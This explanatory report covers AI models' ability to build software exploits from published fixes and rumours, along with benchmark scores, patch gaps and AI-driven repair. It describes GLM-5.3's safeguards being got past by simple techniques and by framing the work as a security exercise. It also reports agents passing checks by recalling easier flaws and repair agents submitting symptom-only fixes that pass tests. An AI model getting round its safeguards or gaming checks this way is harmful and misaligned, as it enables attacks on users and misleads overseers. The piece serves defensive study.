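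With so few contracts, the dollar gap may depend on one or two large ones. The share of contracts exploited is a steadier measure, but Mythos Preview has already reached 100%. Cheng and colleagues also report that the amount Anthropic's latest models steal has doubled every 0.7 months, faster than the earlier 1.1 months. That rate can't continue on this test. It would mean a more than hundred-thousandfold increase in a year, and a model that exploits every contract can only improve by taking more of the money in each.

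### GPT-6 Astra and other later models

In September GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model had five attempts at each flaw and got full marks if any of them achieved code execution. Otherwise, it got credit for the share of the 16 checks it had passed. A score of 100% therefore means that Astra ran its own code in all 41 tasks, which it did even at the lowest level of reasoning effort that OpenAI tried.

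Anthropic instead reports the share of attempts that succeeded. Mythos 5.1 built full exploits in 222 of 410 attempts, or 54%, with and without coaching. A model with a 54% chance on every flaw would succeed at least once in five attempts 98% of the time. Mythos 5.1's chances surely vary from flaw to flaw, so its score by OpenAI's method would probably be below 98%, but the gap between 54% and 100% comes largely from how the two companies count successes.

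Some companies that sell or write about security tools have repeated scores from the developers' own comparison tables. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity* quotes OpenAI's figures for Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and FireCompass quotes Anthropic's for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* covers a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI made for verified defenders. The table below adds these scores to those OpenAI published with Astra.

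| Model | ExploitBench, with partial credit | ExploitGym, defences off | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 34% | 13.4% | FireCompass; Wang and colleagues |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 74.2% | 17.5% | Penligent; Wang and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | – | FireCompass |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 78% | 28.4% | Penligent; OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | – | 39.5% | Neowin |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% | OpenAI |
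| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | 30.4% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% | OpenAI |

These figures show large differences between models reliably, but not small ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's ExploitBench score rose from 73.5% to 78.5% after OpenAI changed its scoring and test system. The scores also include partial credit, so they can be much higher than the share of flaws a model fully exploited. GPT-5.5 earned 34% with almost no code execution, and Mythos Preview earned 74.2% although it fully exploited only about half the flaws.

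The ExploitGym conditions changed too. The first two models had two hours for each of 898 tasks. The later version has 869 tasks and keeps agents offline throughout, partly to make it harder for them to break out of the test. OpenAI set no time limit for Sol or Astra but did limit how much they could write. It says dropping the time limit made little difference because both models are fast. Opus 5's score of 22.0% therefore doesn't prove that it had overtaken Mythos Preview.

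ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI that an attacker could probably use only 60–70% of its flaws to run code. If so, Astra's 42.4% means it solved about two thirds of the solvable tasks, while Mythos Preview solved about a quarter.

GPT-5.5-Cyber is an exception because it scored almost as high as Astra even though its base model dates from April. Neowin doesn't report a time limit, so GPT-5.5-Cyber may have been tested under more generous conditions. Still, its score suggests that OpenAI could get much more from GPT-5.5 than the model's original result showed.

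Google's models are harder to compare. Gemini 3.1 Pro was far behind the leaders in May, and OpenAI's comparison has no exploit scores for the later Gemini 3.8 Flash. The table also doesn't include newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and the model in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, so these September scores may not reflect the current limit.

Safeguards keep ordinary customers from using much of the exploit-building ability measured in these tests. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's usual filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task, and in 88% of cases the filters stopped it before its first action. Claude Fable 5.1, the version of Mythos 5.1 on general sale, passes requests flagged by its filters to the weaker Opus 4.8. At launch, Astra refused to write even a proof of concept for a vulnerability.

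### What the models may have remembered

All 41 ExploitBench flaws are public, and models may have been trained on published accounts of how to exploit some of them. ExploitBench's random checks prevent an agent from copying an address from someone else's exploit, but not from remembering the method. Lee and Brumley say that agents drew on known techniques, much as a human researcher would, and that they saw agents working from the fix instead of reproducing a known exploit. They don't claim to have ruled out memorisation in every case.

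People had already published exploits for CVE-2023-6702, the flaw that Mythos Preview exploited by the route Lee had rejected. Those exploits worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview's worked almost every time. According to Lee, there was no public information on the technique Mythos Preview used for it to copy.

Astra had more trouble with the same flaw. OpenAI says that in one attempt, Astra failed to write a working exploit from the description and fix, then recalled a different V8 flaw, CVE-2024-0517, and used it to run its own code. ExploitBench's final check proves that the code ran but not which flaw the agent used, so an agent can pass by recalling an easier one. ExploitGym's judge would reject such an exploit. OpenAI concludes that recalling other flaws in this way may have inflated Astra's perfect score.

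To reduce this problem, OpenAI built a second version of ExploitBench from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. During the test, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in its exploits.

Memory isn't the only possible reason for the drop from 100% to 39.0%. The new test requires exploits against official releases of Chrome as well as V8, and some of its flaws may be impossible to exploit under its rules. The scoring also differs, since the original test gave full marks for one success in five attempts. The new test has 20 flaws, so the share a model solved would be a multiple of 5%, and 39.0% must be an average over repeated attempts. Astra could have got that score by solving 8 flaws nearly every time or 16 about half the time.

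The comparison between the two models is more informative, since both faced the same new flaws. OpenAI says that the 300-turn limit lowered Sol's score and that Sol scored 11.5% with fewer limits. Even so, Astra scored more than three times as high, a larger ratio than on the old flaws. This suggests that Astra's advantage didn't come mainly from remembering old exploits, since it would then have shrunk on flaws that neither model had seen.

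SCONE-bench provides similar evidence for Mythos Preview, which beat every other Claude model on contracts that thieves robbed after its training data ended. Most of the flaws in ExploitGym have no published exploit for a model to remember. GPT-5.4, for example, exploited a flaw in V8's compiler that Google's fuzzers reported after the model's training data ended. Memory probably raises scores on older flaws, but it can't explain most of the difference between models.

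### A jump or a steep trend

Cheng and colleagues describe Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits as a step change over earlier models. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 matched it on many cybersecurity tests. To try to resolve the disagreement, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

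Epoch AI found two reasons for the disagreement. Some published comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version in April. Many older tests were also too easy for both models to show a difference between them. The index isn't independent of the results above, though, because ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SCONE-bench account for much of Mythos Preview's lead.

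The size of the jump also depends on which earlier model you compare against. Anthropic went from 15 ExploitGym successes with Opus 4.6 in February to 157 with Mythos Preview in April. OpenAI went from 54 with GPT-5.4 in early March to 120 with GPT-5.5 seven weeks later. Anthropic's increase looks more sudden partly because Opus 4.6 was well behind OpenAI's models at this task. Mythos Preview was also much more expensive to run, so Anthropic's customers had to pay more for the extra skill.

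All-or-nothing scoring also makes steady progress look sudden, because a model can improve at every step of an exploit for months and still score zero. ExploitBench's partial results show some of this progress. Cheng and colleagues say that Claude models began to build primitives inside V8's sandbox, a necessary step towards a full exploit, with Opus 4.6. But steady improvement alone is a poor explanation for the sandbox escapes. Mythos Preview got out of the sandbox on most of the flaws where it had primitives inside, while the public models tested almost never did.

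The evidence fits a steep upward trend, with Mythos Preview several months ahead of it and much better than earlier models at getting past V8's sandbox. Progress since then has been uneven. Mythos 5, in June, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview, while Astra improved greatly on Sol within ten weeks. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available in 6 to 12 months. Less than four months later, OpenAI was selling a model that outscored Mythos Preview on both ExploitBench and ExploitGym, though with safeguards that block exploit writing.

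The next large improvement will be harder to measure because recent models already score at or near the maximum on some tests. Astra has the maximum score on ExploitBench, Mythos 5.1 succeeds in 98% of attempts on Firefox 147, and Mythos Preview had already broken every contract in SCONE-bench.

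## How published fixes are turned into exploits

Several of these tests start from a flaw that developers have already fixed, and in ExploitBench the agent also receives the fix. Real attackers can often start with the same information, because developers have to publish a fix before it can protect anyone.

Suppose the maker of the photo kiosk releases an update whose only change is a new line that rejects captions longer than 100 characters. Anyone who compares the two versions can tell that the old one accepts longer captions and that the maker thought this worth correcting. This comparison, called patch diffing, saves an attacker from searching the rest of the program. The attacker still has to work out how to get a long caption to the faulty line and what to do with the memory it overwrites.

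The patch gap can have two parts. Open-source developers usually add a fix to their public code before they release the version that contains it, and users then take time to install that version. With closed-source software such as Windows, outsiders normally can't see the fix until the update comes out, so the gap is only the time users take to install it.

Either part can last for weeks. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) found that 18 Firefox fixes were public for a median of 19 days before their release. Microsoft's Autopatch service, which manages updates for companies, typically takes seven days to send a Windows update to 90% of devices and doesn't force a restart until day 11. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* explains that companies often test updates first to avoid crashes, and many updates require downtime.

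Defenders could tolerate these delays while exploits took even longer to write. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw it exploited. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in widely used network equipment, took about two weeks to appear. Of 25 N-days that the security company Mandiant analysed in 2020, 16 took attackers a month or more to exploit.

### A hundred old Linux flaws

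Anthropic's first test of this kind used a list of 100 known Linux kernel flaws. Mythos Preview judged 40 of them exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to exploit those succeeded. Carlini and colleagues say the model started with little more than each flaw's catalogue number and a reference to the fix in Linux's public code. It could combine the flaw with others if necessary.

The model exploited more than half of the 40 flaws it chose, or at least 21 of the 100 on the full list. Because it chose the 40 itself, "more than half" isn't its success rate on Linux flaws in general.

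The team describes two of the exploits in detail. The harder one used one flaw to read the kernel's memory and another to make the kernel act on forged data. Building it took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Both exploits need permission to change the computer's network settings, which most hardened machines don't give to ordinary users.

These flaws were old, and in a few cases the model referred to published exploits. The test is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a model could turn a new fix into an exploit.

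### New fixes for Firefox and Windows

Xiao and colleagues measured speed directly in June. For Firefox, they used 18 fixes to the JavaScript engine, 15 from Firefox 148 and three from Firefox 149. The agent received the changed lines, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and test versions of the engine with and without the fix. The team removed the test that Mozilla's developers wrote for each fix, which could have shown the agent how to trigger the flaw. It also withheld Mozilla's private bug reports and gave the agent no internet access.

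A proof of concept counted only if it crashed the unpatched version but not the patched one, which rules out crashes caused by some other flaw. With three attempts per fix, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on two fixes, Opus 4.8 on 11 and Mythos Preview on 14. Mythos Preview's fastest success took about 12 minutes, and 13 of the 14 took no more than 40 minutes. It was also more consistent. With 50 attempts per fix, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven fixes, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 did so on only one.

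The agents then tried to turn their proofs of concept into exploits that could read a secret file. Mythos Preview finished eight, the first in just under an hour and the last after roughly 12 hours. These are the times for the fastest of three attempts, if the attacker works on all the fixes at once. An attacker with this model could have had the first exploit about 18 days before Mozilla released the Firefox version that fixed the flaw. But as in Anthropic's earlier Firefox test, the target was the JavaScript engine alone, without the browser's sandbox.

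The Windows test was harder because the agents had no source code. For each flaw, they had the machine code from before and after the update, a public list of function names, an automatic reconstruction of the old source code, a comparison showing which functions had changed, and Microsoft's short public notice. They could try their attacks on a running copy of Windows as a user with few privileges. All 21 flaws were in the Windows kernel, and each helps someone who already has an account on the machine gain more control over it. The flaws dated from January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have remembered anyone's exploits.

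Mythos Preview produced its first proof of concept in 31 minutes. Within six hours it had proofs of concept for 18 of the 21 flaws, at a total cost of about $2,200. Each of the 18 crashed Windows to its blue error screen. The model turned only eight of the 21 flaws into full exploits that gave the ordinary user complete control, at a cost of $15,700, or about $2,000 each.

| Result | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
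|---|---|---|
| Firefox: proof of concept (18 fixes) | 14 | 11 |
| Firefox: exploit of the JavaScript engine | 8 | 2 |
| Windows: crash (21 flaws) | 18 | 15 |
| Windows: complete control | 8 | 0 |

News reports differ on how long the Windows exploits took. Axios gives 5.7 hours for the slowest, but SecurityWeek says the model needed up to 18 hours for all eight. Axios' figure is probably for the slowest crash, since it fits the six hours Xiao and colleagues give for the 18 proofs of concept. Even 18 hours is far less than the seven days Autopatch typically needs.

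Xiao and colleagues' results are more modest than their conclusion that one person without special expertise can now turn a month's fixes into working exploits in an afternoon. The model exploited fewer than half of the flaws on either target, and the slower exploits took much longer than an afternoon. Specialists had also built the scaffold and switched off the safeguards.

They also suggest that Microsoft may need to change how it rates flaws. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 13 of those. A proof of concept that only causes a crash doesn't contradict Microsoft's rating, so the better evidence is a flaw rated "unlikely" that the model exploited to take complete control.

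### Six versions of Firefox

In both of Anthropic's tests, people told the model which flaws to work on. Someone watching Firefox's public code has to pick out the security fixes from all the other changes, and Mozilla makes this harder by describing the fixes as ordinary improvements. In Epoch AI's experiment in October, the model also had to pick out the fixes itself.

Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai had released in August. Anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model privately, so its developer can't monitor how they use it or take it back. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity tests, about level with the best closed models from six or seven months earlier.

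In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) wanted to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), they gave the model a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and all the information that was public on the day that version was released. They first instructed it to look for fixes that had not yet reached the main release. Without further human help, it then had to recognise the security fixes, choose which flaws to use and decide how to combine them.

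The goal was a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. A criminal could use such a page to steal saved passwords, or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. This goal was much more realistic than attacking the JavaScript engine alone, because the exploit had to get past the rest of Firefox's defences.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, from Firefox 156.0 to 158.0.1. Each attempt was limited to 48 hours, and the fastest success took about 12 hours. Computing cost about $1,000 per version.

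That price leaves out the preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and experiments to build a realistic offline environment, and only about $6,000 of that went to the six successful attacks. A real attacker wouldn't need to recreate the internet as it was on a past date, but would probably have to pay for some failed experiments before the first success. After that, $1,000 is a reasonable estimate for each new version, as long as the same methods keep working.

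Published fixes were not enough to exploit the most recent versions of Firefox. In one attempt, GLM-5.3 found an upcoming fix for a memory flaw and used the flaw to read and change memory inside the browser, but Firefox's other protections still kept it away from the file. To get past them, it needed a zero-day, a second vulnerability that nobody had published or fixed. It found one by itself, and KIberblick reports that it found the same one in every attempt.

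The experiment therefore tested more than patch diffing. Without the zero-day, GLM-5.3 might have failed on the newest versions, however well it analysed the fixes. The six successes are also not fully independent, because several relied on the same zero-day. But a flaw that a freely available model finds every time is unlikely to stay secret for long, since other people can run the same model. Epoch AI reported the zero-day to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Epoch AI expects the fix to make similar attacks considerably harder, but it had not tested them on the new version.

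Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although Epoch AI also spent around $100,000 on those. Chrome may be harder to attack, but the set-up could also explain the difference, or Firefox may just have happened to have one unpublished flaw that the model could easily find. Ament and colleagues don't treat the result as good evidence that Chrome is safe. They think better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed, and they mention Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights were due in early November.

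Neither GLM-5.3 nor any of the companies running it stopped the experiment. Epoch AI had described the task as a security exercise, and any attacker could do the same. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's experience is consistent with their findings about GLM-5.3's safeguards.

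### When a rumour is enough

Before a fix is ready, developers usually try to protect users by agreeing to keep the flaw secret, an arrangement known as an embargo. It rests on the idea that outsiders can't do much without the details. Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer science professor at Cambridge and a core maintainer of the compiler for the OCaml programming language (Willison, 2026), found in August that an agent needed very few details.

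*Just a rumour of a bug is enough to find a security exploit* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes a flaw in cohttp, an OCaml library for web servers. A request could make a server return files from outside the folder it was meant to share. Madhavapeddy received a private report of the flaw and, before studying the proposed fix, asked an AI agent to look for problems in how the code handled file paths. Anthropic's Claude Fable refused because of its cybersecurity safeguards. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, found several related flaws. It also built an exploit for a test server in under a minute.

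Madhavapeddy then posted the proposed fix publicly so that more people could review it. A release would normally have followed within a week or two, but about ten minutes after the post, someone began probing Madhavapeddy's own website for the same kind of flaw.

The probes came after the fix was public, so they are evidence of how short the patch gap has become, but they don't show that an AI model was responsible. The timing could even be a coincidence, because flaws of this kind are common and automated scanners have looked for them on websites for many years. However, Madhavapeddy says the probes matched the exact pattern.

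The evidence about rumours comes from Madhavapeddy's own test, in which the agent had no fix to read but knew which code to examine and what kind of mistake to look for. Many rumours would give less detail than that, and the flaw was simple compared with those in a browser or a kernel.

Even so, a small hint helps a lot because it narrows the search. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost up to $20,000 for a thousand runs. Suppose an attacker plans one run for each of a program's 1,000 files, at $20 a run, and then hears that the flaw is somewhere in the ten files that handle logins. The search now costs $200 instead of $20,000. The attacker also knows there is a flaw to find, so it makes sense to keep trying after the first few runs fail.

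The University of Illinois test of GPT-4, which Madhavapeddy cites, roughly shows how much information about a flaw helps an AI agent exploit it. Without the public descriptions of the 15 flaws, the agent's success rate fell from 87% to 7% (one flaw). However, a full description reveals far more than a rumour, and newer models need less help.

Madhavapeddy argues that embargoes no longer give developers extra time, because a question on a mailing list or an odd change in a forgotten copy of the code could alert someone else's agent. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, brought the warning to a wider audience in September, along with Willison's comment that open-source projects need new ways to protect their users.

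Embargoes can also fail. Kershaw (2026), in *This Week In Security*, reports that two leaked in October and November, both for flaws that the security company Calif had found. The October leak revealed details of a PHP flaw, and PHP's developers had to rush their release. In November, a Java embargo leaked. Calif announced on 17 November that it would publish early because of the leak, and Oracle and the OpenJDK project released fixes that afternoon. Kershaw doesn't attribute either leak to AI, but agents make a partial leak more dangerous than before.

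A total ban on hints would be hard to keep because maintainers have to discuss a flaw with somebody to fix it, and some want more openness, as curl's team does for less serious reports. If an agent can find a minor flaw from a rumour, keeping it secret takes up maintainers' time and protects users very little. For severe flaws, even a few days of secrecy may still be worth the effort.

### Faster releases and private fixes

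Browser makers have responded mainly by releasing updates more often. By June, Mozilla had moved Firefox's small updates from monthly to roughly weekly. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) say in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Firefox has followed a faster release cycle since September. Chrome now also has weekly updates.

If fixes enter the public code evenly through the week and always go out with the next weekly release, they are public for three and a half days on average before users can get them. GLM-5.3 needed less than two days for its exploits. Five in seven fixes would be public for more than two days, even if every user installed the update immediately.

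Epoch AI's results suggest this is a real problem. The six versions that GLM-5.3 compromised came out over 40 days, so each was the current version for less than a week on average. Some fixes also spend time in a test version before they reach the main release. Ament and colleagues want developers to shorten that stage and to assume that attackers will use any fix as soon as it appears in public code.

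They also recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. This would remove the first part of the patch gap, but fewer people could check the fix for mistakes. Madhavapeddy posted the cohttp fix in public for that reason. The second part would remain, because attackers can study the update itself. The Windows test showed that Mythos Preview can do this without source code. Epoch AI has not tested whether open-weight models can.

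Mozilla restricts access to its reports on fixed security bugs until most users have updated. That probably slows human attackers more than it does agents. The models in Anthropic's June study had no access to those reports, and Mythos Preview still exploited eight of the 18 flaws.

Epoch AI also suggests that developers avoid publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. Developers would then leave one of the flaws unfixed for longer, which is risky if a model can find that flaw without seeing a fix, as GLM-5.3 did with the Firefox flaw.

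Browsers can have weekly releases because they update themselves. Madhavapeddy points out that projects such as OCaml don't control the machines that run their software, so they can't send fixes straight to users. A reader's summary on Schneier's blog lists some of his proposals, including private development, continuous releases and "virtual patching", in which a service between the internet and the vulnerable program blocks attacks before the real fix arrives. Even after a fix for the Java flaw is released, administrators have to replace Java everywhere they run it, including the copies packaged inside other applications. Tools that check a program's libraries won't find those copies.

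Phones and home routers often wait weeks or months for updates, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, expect attacks that exploit these delays to increase as open-weight models improve. Xiao and colleagues worry about medical devices and factory equipment, which owners can update only during planned maintenance. They see more hope for these machines in rewriting important components in memory-safe languages and adding mitigations that block whole classes of exploit, so that there are fewer flaws to fix. Carlini and colleagues advise everyone else to turn on automatic updates and to treat security fixes in borrowed components as urgent. They also think developers may have to release more fixes outside the normal schedule, without waiting for evidence of an attack.

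Ament and colleagues make no claim about how open-weight models will change the overall balance between attack and defence. Besides building an exploit, an attacker has to find vulnerable targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, which none of these experiments tested. Defenders can use the same models, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge despite their concern about GLM-5.3. Mozilla fixed the second Firefox flaw because GLM-5.3 had found it for Epoch AI, but by then the model had already shown that it could exploit the flaw in several versions that people had been running.

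## How models write fixes, and how quickly fixes arrive

Suppose the photo kiosk's maker learns that a long caption crashes the machine. One programmer makes the kiosk ignore the error, but the caption still spills into neighbouring memory. Another removes captions, which fixes the flaw but takes away a feature customers like. A third limits captions on prints to 100 characters but forgets that photo mugs use a separate copy of the same code.

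A correct fix removes the cause of the vulnerability everywhere it occurs and keeps the rest of the program working. The maintainers, who will have to look after the new code, must also accept it, and they may reject a working fix that doesn't follow their project's conventions.

### The repair loop

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) examined seven automated repair systems in *SoK* and found that all use much the same loop. The agent usually starts with an input that triggers the flaw and the sanitizer's report of the crash. It searches the code for the cause, proposes a change, rebuilds the program and runs the triggering input again. If the program still crashes or no longer builds, the agent reads the error and tries another change. Once the crash is gone, most systems run the project's own tests to see whether the change broke anything.

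Ben Asher and colleagues found that Claude writes much better fixes when it can check that the flaw is gone and the program still works. They consider a fix plausible only if it passes both checks, and advise maintainers to review such fixes as carefully as they would a stranger's code.

The first step, finding the mistake, is often the hardest, because a program can crash a long way from the code that caused the crash. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes a crash that looked like an ordinary write past the end of a block of memory but came from a mistake in how the program tracked nested elements while reading an XML file. CodeMender, Google DeepMind's repair agent, used a debugger and a code search tool to find the mistake, and the fix changed only a few lines.

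Google's Chrome team has added a simulated code review to its process for writing fixes. One agent proposes several fixes and a critic agent chooses among them, and the two go back and forth until the code works and follows the project's style. Other agents write tests for the many kinds of device Chrome runs on, which Google says can save a developer weeks. A developer then reviews the result. By July 2026, models were drafting fixes for most of Chrome's vulnerabilities.

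### Fixes that pass every test and are still wrong

Zhang and colleagues tested two repair agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and a much simpler system called MultiRetrieval, on 63 flaws that organisers had planted in real programs for a competition. Both agents used models from 2025. Each fix had to build, stop the crash and pass the project's tests. Two experts then read the fixes that passed.

| Agent | Flaws with a fix that passed the automatic checks | Correct | Wrong |
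|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 33 | 20 (38%) |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 31 | 26 (46%) |

Going by the automatic checks alone, MultiRetrieval looks like the better agent, although it produced slightly fewer correct fixes.

Some of the wrong fixes were incomplete, and others treated only the symptom. For example, an agent might cap the number of times an endless loop could repeat without correcting the mistake that kept it going. In the Mongoose networking library, the sanitizer's reports listed different files from the ones used to build the test program, so the agents repaired the wrong copy of the code.

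Other fixes changed what the program did. One stopped an image library from crashing but gave pictures the wrong colours at the edges. Another, in a program that unpacks archives, rewrote links between files when it should only have checked where they led. One fix introduced a new bug, a memory leak.

A project's tests miss these mistakes because they cover only what its developers thought to check. Repair systems can catch more of them by trying several triggering inputs, fuzzing the repaired program for a few minutes or asking another model to criticise the change. The more accurate systems in the competition used at least one of these methods, but even the two highest-scoring teams got 16% and 21% of their submitted fixes wrong. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but the tests are no better at catching those they still make.

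### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The competition was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Seven of the 42 teams that entered reached the final in August 2025. Their systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. The systems received either a whole program or a recent change to one, and had to find the flaws, prove they were real and fix them. The organisers modelled most of the 63 planted flaws on old ones but wrote them for the competition, so that they could not have appeared in any model's training data.

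Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. A fix earned up to six points and a proof up to two, and teams lost points for inaccurate submissions. The organisers tested each fix against the triggering inputs from all the teams, which exposes a fix that blocks only one route to the fault.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and fixed 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, they found 37% and fixed 25%. Fixes took 45 minutes on average.

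No single system matched these totals, which combine the results of seven systems. The final also tested reliability as much as skill. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary fuzzing alone could find 34 of the flaws, and that either of their two repair agents could fix about half. They estimate that a system that did only this without breaking down would have finished in the top three. Several systems broke down. Compiling the test programs for Wireshark, a network analysis tool, took about a terabyte of disk space, which probably stopped the second- and third-placed systems partway through the final.

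DARPA gives an average cost of $152 per "task", but not every task is a fix. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as any successful proof or fix, a correct judgement of someone else's report, or a bundle linking these. The teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them fixed. At $152 per task, that total would cover about 2,360 tasks. Seven teams could not have completed that many with 63 flaws unless the count includes repeats. One failing system submitted over 1,200 proofs of the same flaw.

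The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially reported 18 and said the systems had fixed 11 of them, all in Java programs. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with 12 fixed. DARPA then offered the finalists another $1.4 million in prizes for using their systems on important software, and by March 2026 they had found 83 more vulnerabilities, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

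Fixing was somewhat harder than finding in this competition, since the systems fixed about 80% of the planted flaws they found. Eight bundles lost points, seven of them because the fix was wrong. Flaws that left few clues were especially hard to fix. No system fixed any of four endless loops in the Java programs, because a program that hangs gives an agent much less information than a crash report does.

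Competitors in the final did not have to write exploits. In March 2026, Ben Asher and colleagues wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, which gave defenders an advantage. They expected the advantage to be temporary, and a month later Mythos Preview was far better than Opus 4.6 at exploiting flaws. Carlini and colleagues say the same general improvements also made the new model much better at writing fixes.

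### What maintainers accepted

In its first six months, up to October 2025, CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, some as large as 4.5 million lines of code. Human researchers reviewed every fix before sending it.

Google now attaches CodeMender's fixes to bug reports from OSS-Fuzz. Kilian and Ingram explain in *From Finding to Fixing* (2026) that many maintainers have received AI-written fixes that took more time to review than they saved. Google therefore sends no fixes to projects that ban AI-written code, and its engineers check each proposed fix while the service is in beta. The service so far covers only memory-safety flaws in C and C++ programs.

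CodeMender can also protect code before anyone finds a particular flaw. In libwebp, a widely used image library, it added notes giving the size of each block of memory. The compiler uses these notes to insert checks that stop the program from writing past the end of a block. Attackers once used a flaw in libwebp to break into iPhones without the owner tapping anything. Popa and Flynn say these checks would have made that flaw impossible to exploit.

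OpenAI's programme for defenders is called Daybreak. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), the bottleneck has moved from finding vulnerabilities to fixing them. Part of the programme, Patch the Planet, pays security researchers to check the models' findings and fixes before a maintainer sees them. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported in June that maintainers had already merged 37 changes.

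By October the totals on OpenAI's *Daybreak* page had risen to 858 issues in 41 projects. The researchers and models had produced 263 fixes, and maintainers had accepted 143 (54%), or one accepted fix for every six issues. The other 120 may still be waiting for a decision, so 54% may not be the final acceptance rate. The count of fixes may also include work that doesn't repair a vulnerability, since the changes merged by June included new tests, security tools and features that maintainers had wanted for some time.

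OpenAI reports far larger numbers for Codex Security, its tool for scanning and repairing code. By June, customers' reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and an automatic check had classified about 500,000 more as fixed. These figures don't show how many of the findings were serious or how many of the fixes a model wrote.

Claude's suggested fixes for Firefox helped win Mozilla's trust, but Mozilla fixed the flaws independently. Ben Asher and colleagues don't say whether Mozilla used any of Claude's code. A suggested fix can help even if the maintainer discards it, because it shows where the mistake might be.

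### Project Glasswing and its backlog

Project Glasswing gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview so they could secure their own software. Within about a month, they had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the model's false-positive rate better than that of human testers. Most partners have not published details, so outsiders can't tell how many of these flaws have been fixed.

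Much more information is public about Anthropic's own scans of open-source software. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities found by then. The later figures come from Anthropic, except September's, which Garrity collected from the company's dashboard and records.

| Date (2026) | Candidate vulnerabilities | Reported to maintainers | Fixed |
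|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| September | 26,153 | About 2,560 | 421 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

By November, maintainers had fixed 12% of the flaws reported to them and 1.7% of all candidates. Between May and November they fixed about 100 a month, while Anthropic's models found 28 new candidates for every fix. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the flaws in the 4,458 reports still open, even if no more arrived. Some of those reports will turn out to be duplicates or bugs that maintainers choose not to fix.

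In June, Bruce Schneier wrote on Schneier on Security that there was "something fishy" about data that showed so many vulnerabilities and almost no fixes. Anthropic had given three reasons for the small number of fixes in May: many reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers get before publication, some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers had too much work.

The first reason no longer explains much, because by early October all the reports sent before 22 May had passed even the extended limit of 135 days. Even if all 629 fixes recorded by November were for these 1,596 reports, about 60% of the reports would still be unfixed. Unannounced fixes and reports that Anthropic later withdrew or marked as duplicates probably account for some of the gap between reports and fixes. The records are also inconsistent. In September Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes,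 but Garrity found only 202 in its detailed ledger.

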